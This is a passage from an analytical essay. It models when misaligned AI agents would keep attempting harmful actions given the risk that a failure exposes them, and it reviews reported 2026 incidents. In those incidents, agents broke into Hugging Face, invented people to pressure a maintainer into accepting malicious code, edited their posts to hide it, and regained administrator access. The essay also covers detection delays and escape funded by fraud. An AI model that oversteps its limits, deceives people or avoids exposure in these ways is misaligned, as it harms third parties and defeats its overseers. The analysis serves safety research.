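The case against the comparison with spam is that failures have different consequences. A spammer loses nothing when a message goes unanswered, but if one copy of an agent reveals its misalignment, the developer may investigate, restrict or retrain every copy.

Let q be the chance that a failed try exposes the agent and ends the tries of all its copies. (The layered-defence model used the same letter for a different quantity.) As at a single layer of defence, each try ends in success (probability p), exposure (probability (1−p)q) or an unnoticed failure that allows another try. If p and q stay the same from try to try, the agent's chance of ever succeeding is

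p / (p + (1−p)q),

or roughly p/(p + q) when both are small. The cost of computing doesn't appear in the formula, so even free tries run into this ceiling.

| Exposure per failed try (q) | Chance of ever succeeding, p = 1 in 100 | Chance of ever succeeding, p = 1 in 1,000 | Tries that give 95% of that chance, p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 91% | 50% | 1,500 |
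| 1% | 50% | 9% | 270 |
| 5% | 17% | 2% | 57 |

If each attempt has a one-in-1,000 chance of success and a 5% chance of exposure, an agent that could make a million attempts gains almost nothing from being able to make more than 57, because the developer has nearly always stopped it by then.

This ceiling applies even if the agent is indifferent to exposure, because a copy that no longer runs can't try again. An agent that cares about exposure has a stricter rule. Let K be its loss from exposure, measured in the same units as V and including everything its other copies might have achieved. With free computing, a try is worthwhile only if pV is greater than (1−p)qK. If K is ten times V, the success rate has to be more than about ten times the exposure rate.

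Unreliability therefore restrains a patient agent with long-term plans more than a reckless one, because more than a few failures would ruin those plans, while a reckless agent keeps trying until somebody stops it. The July agents look much more like the reckless kind, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what a patient agent would do.

The ceiling also holds only if exposure stops every copy at once. Suppose the agents together make 1,000 tries a day, each with the same 5% chance of exposure and one in 1,000 chance of success. The first exposure comes after about 20 tries, or half an hour. If the developer then needs an hour to stop all the copies, they make about 40 more tries, and the expected total is 0.06 successes. If the developer needs 22 days, they make about 22,000 more tries, and the expected total is about 22 successes.

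### How late people noticed

Examples of both delays occurred in the summer of 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking test in which AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and none of the serious attempts succeeded.

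The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one machine, and staff ended every run within an hour. One alert for 19 actions would put q at about 5%, though a single alert is hardly enough to estimate a rate. The agent continued after the maintainer refused, editing its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considering a new identity.

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble much earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses. In late May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders traced a monitoring alert to ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed a shared server. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents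 had a new message board, and from 11 to 13 July they were inside Hugging Face's systems. The alert that led OpenAI to shut the tests down came on 19 July, 22 days after the first one.

The crash fits Herley's observation that large attacks are hard to hide because their volume draws attention. But OpenAI treated it as a security fault to repair, and the leaders who handled it didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. Exposure protects other people only if somebody notices it, traces it to the right agents and decides to stop them. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July.

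Other cases took months to surface.

| Case (2026) | First known action | Found or reported | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking test | 25 July | 28 July | AISI's monitoring |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 16 to 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Test tokens spent without permission | 26 June | 25 September | OpenAI |
| Three break-ins by Anthropic's models | April | 24 July | Anthropic |
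| Suspected agent attempts on a Canadian government website | 28 May | 28 September | Transluce, an outside evaluator |

Anthropic found its cases only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted a review, and the two victims it could reach had noticed nothing. The Canadian attempts apparently failed, according to AP's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), and Transluce couldn't confidently link them to OpenAI. If agents did make those attempts, failing did not expose the agents for four months. The table can include only cases that somebody eventually found, so the typical delay may well be longer than it shows. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

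### What exposure cost the other copies

After OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, its response extended well beyond the 700 that took part. By 23 July, it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models and locking away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though it missed one version until 29 July. On 25 July, it stopped training and running the main model and everything derived from it.

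OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for the latest models it planned to release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and reports "great cost and delays" to its research. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that company paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. Some of that training was still on hold at the end of August. (Anthropic had also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but that effort began in April, before it knew of the incidents.)

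In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counts this as the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

So one group's exposure did set back all the copies, along with some models that had taken no part. But the setback was mostly temporary. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. METR's president wrote *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) for a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue agents, but President Trump ruled out "putting on brakes". For an agent that cares about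 its successors, K looks smaller than it would be if the shutdown were permanent.

Stopping the agents that did the damage may not be enough, because later agents can use what the earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, before OpenAI shut its models down, agents from a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left on a shared server and used it to regain administrator access.

Developers bear the cost of all this, as email users bear the cost of spam. METR spent about $400,000 on computing over six days to analyse some 1,300 transcripts of the July agents, or roughly $300 per transcript. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem, and expects staff to pause the work if they can't rule out a real one within another 30 minutes. An agent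 making 1,000 tries a day could make about 40 more in that hour.

OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate probably overstates how well the system works.

### Will people trust an unreliable agent with anything dangerous?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that the ordinary way of adopting technology protects against much of this, because people give a system consequential work only after it has done well at less consequential work. An agent that misreads instructions or takes reckless shortcuts should therefore fail at a small task and never get the larger one.

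The July agents don't fit this argument well, because nobody had given them the larger job. They were still in testing, with safeguards reduced so that OpenAI could measure their capabilities, and they got access to Hugging Face by breaking in. Small early failures didn't give enough warning either. OpenAI had several and carried on, and Anthropic reports that its audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe.

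The argument fits what happened next better. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its unauthorised behaviour, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of a product that fails its trials. In AISI's test, ordinary precautions were enough, since the project's maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected it. AISI adds that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert. So an agent's unreliability protects others only when somebody responds to its failures.

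There is also some dispute over how much these incidents show about misalignment. Anthropic first described its three cases as closer to an operational failure, because it had told the models that everything they could reach was simulated. A month later, it attributed those cases and the AISI incident partly to two faults in the models, which explained away evidence that a target was real and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In all these cases, the agents were pursuing assigned tasks by means that nobody had approved, not building up power for purposes of their own.

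### An agent that has to pay its own way

An agent running on its developer's computers gets free computing, but the developer can shut the agent down. The agent could avoid this by copying itself to machines elsewhere, but someone would have to pay for those machines, so Herley's profit condition would apply again.

In 2024, METR analyzed rogue replication, in which AI agents escape human control, earn money and use it to run more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents becoming numerous. It suggested that the agents could pay for computing through email fraud against companies, and that the authorities would struggle to shut down copies spread across many hidden groups of machines.

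Earning enough to keep a copy running looks easy on the phishing figures from Heiding and colleagues. If a copy costs $50 a day to run, it would need to send between 30 and 115 emails a day, since an AI-written email brings in $1.72 on average at their median conversion rate and 44 cents at the lowest. But those averages leave out the work of getting money out of the victim's account. Storm's owners avoided most running costs by hijacking home computers, but few home computers can run a large language model.

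*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, by Schneier, includes an account of an agent trying to earn money honestly. The sender claims to be an AI agent with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. Nobody has verified this, and when a reader suggested that a person might be behind it, Schneier replied that this was possible. The sender reports that before any site checked its identity, it was stopped by CAPTCHAs or blocked because of its internet address or new account. Payment services took two days to release money, which was longer than it had. A marketplace for AI agents let it in, but the only task it could have finished in time required a deposit of $13.27.

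The obstacles in that account are mostly defences against ordinary spam and fraud. A criminal agent could get past some of them by stealing accounts that already have a history, and an agent with more money could wait for payments and survive more failures. A newly escaped copy that has to pay for its own computing would start with neither stolen accounts nor extra money. It could go broke before its first success, like the attacker with $10,000 in Herley's example.
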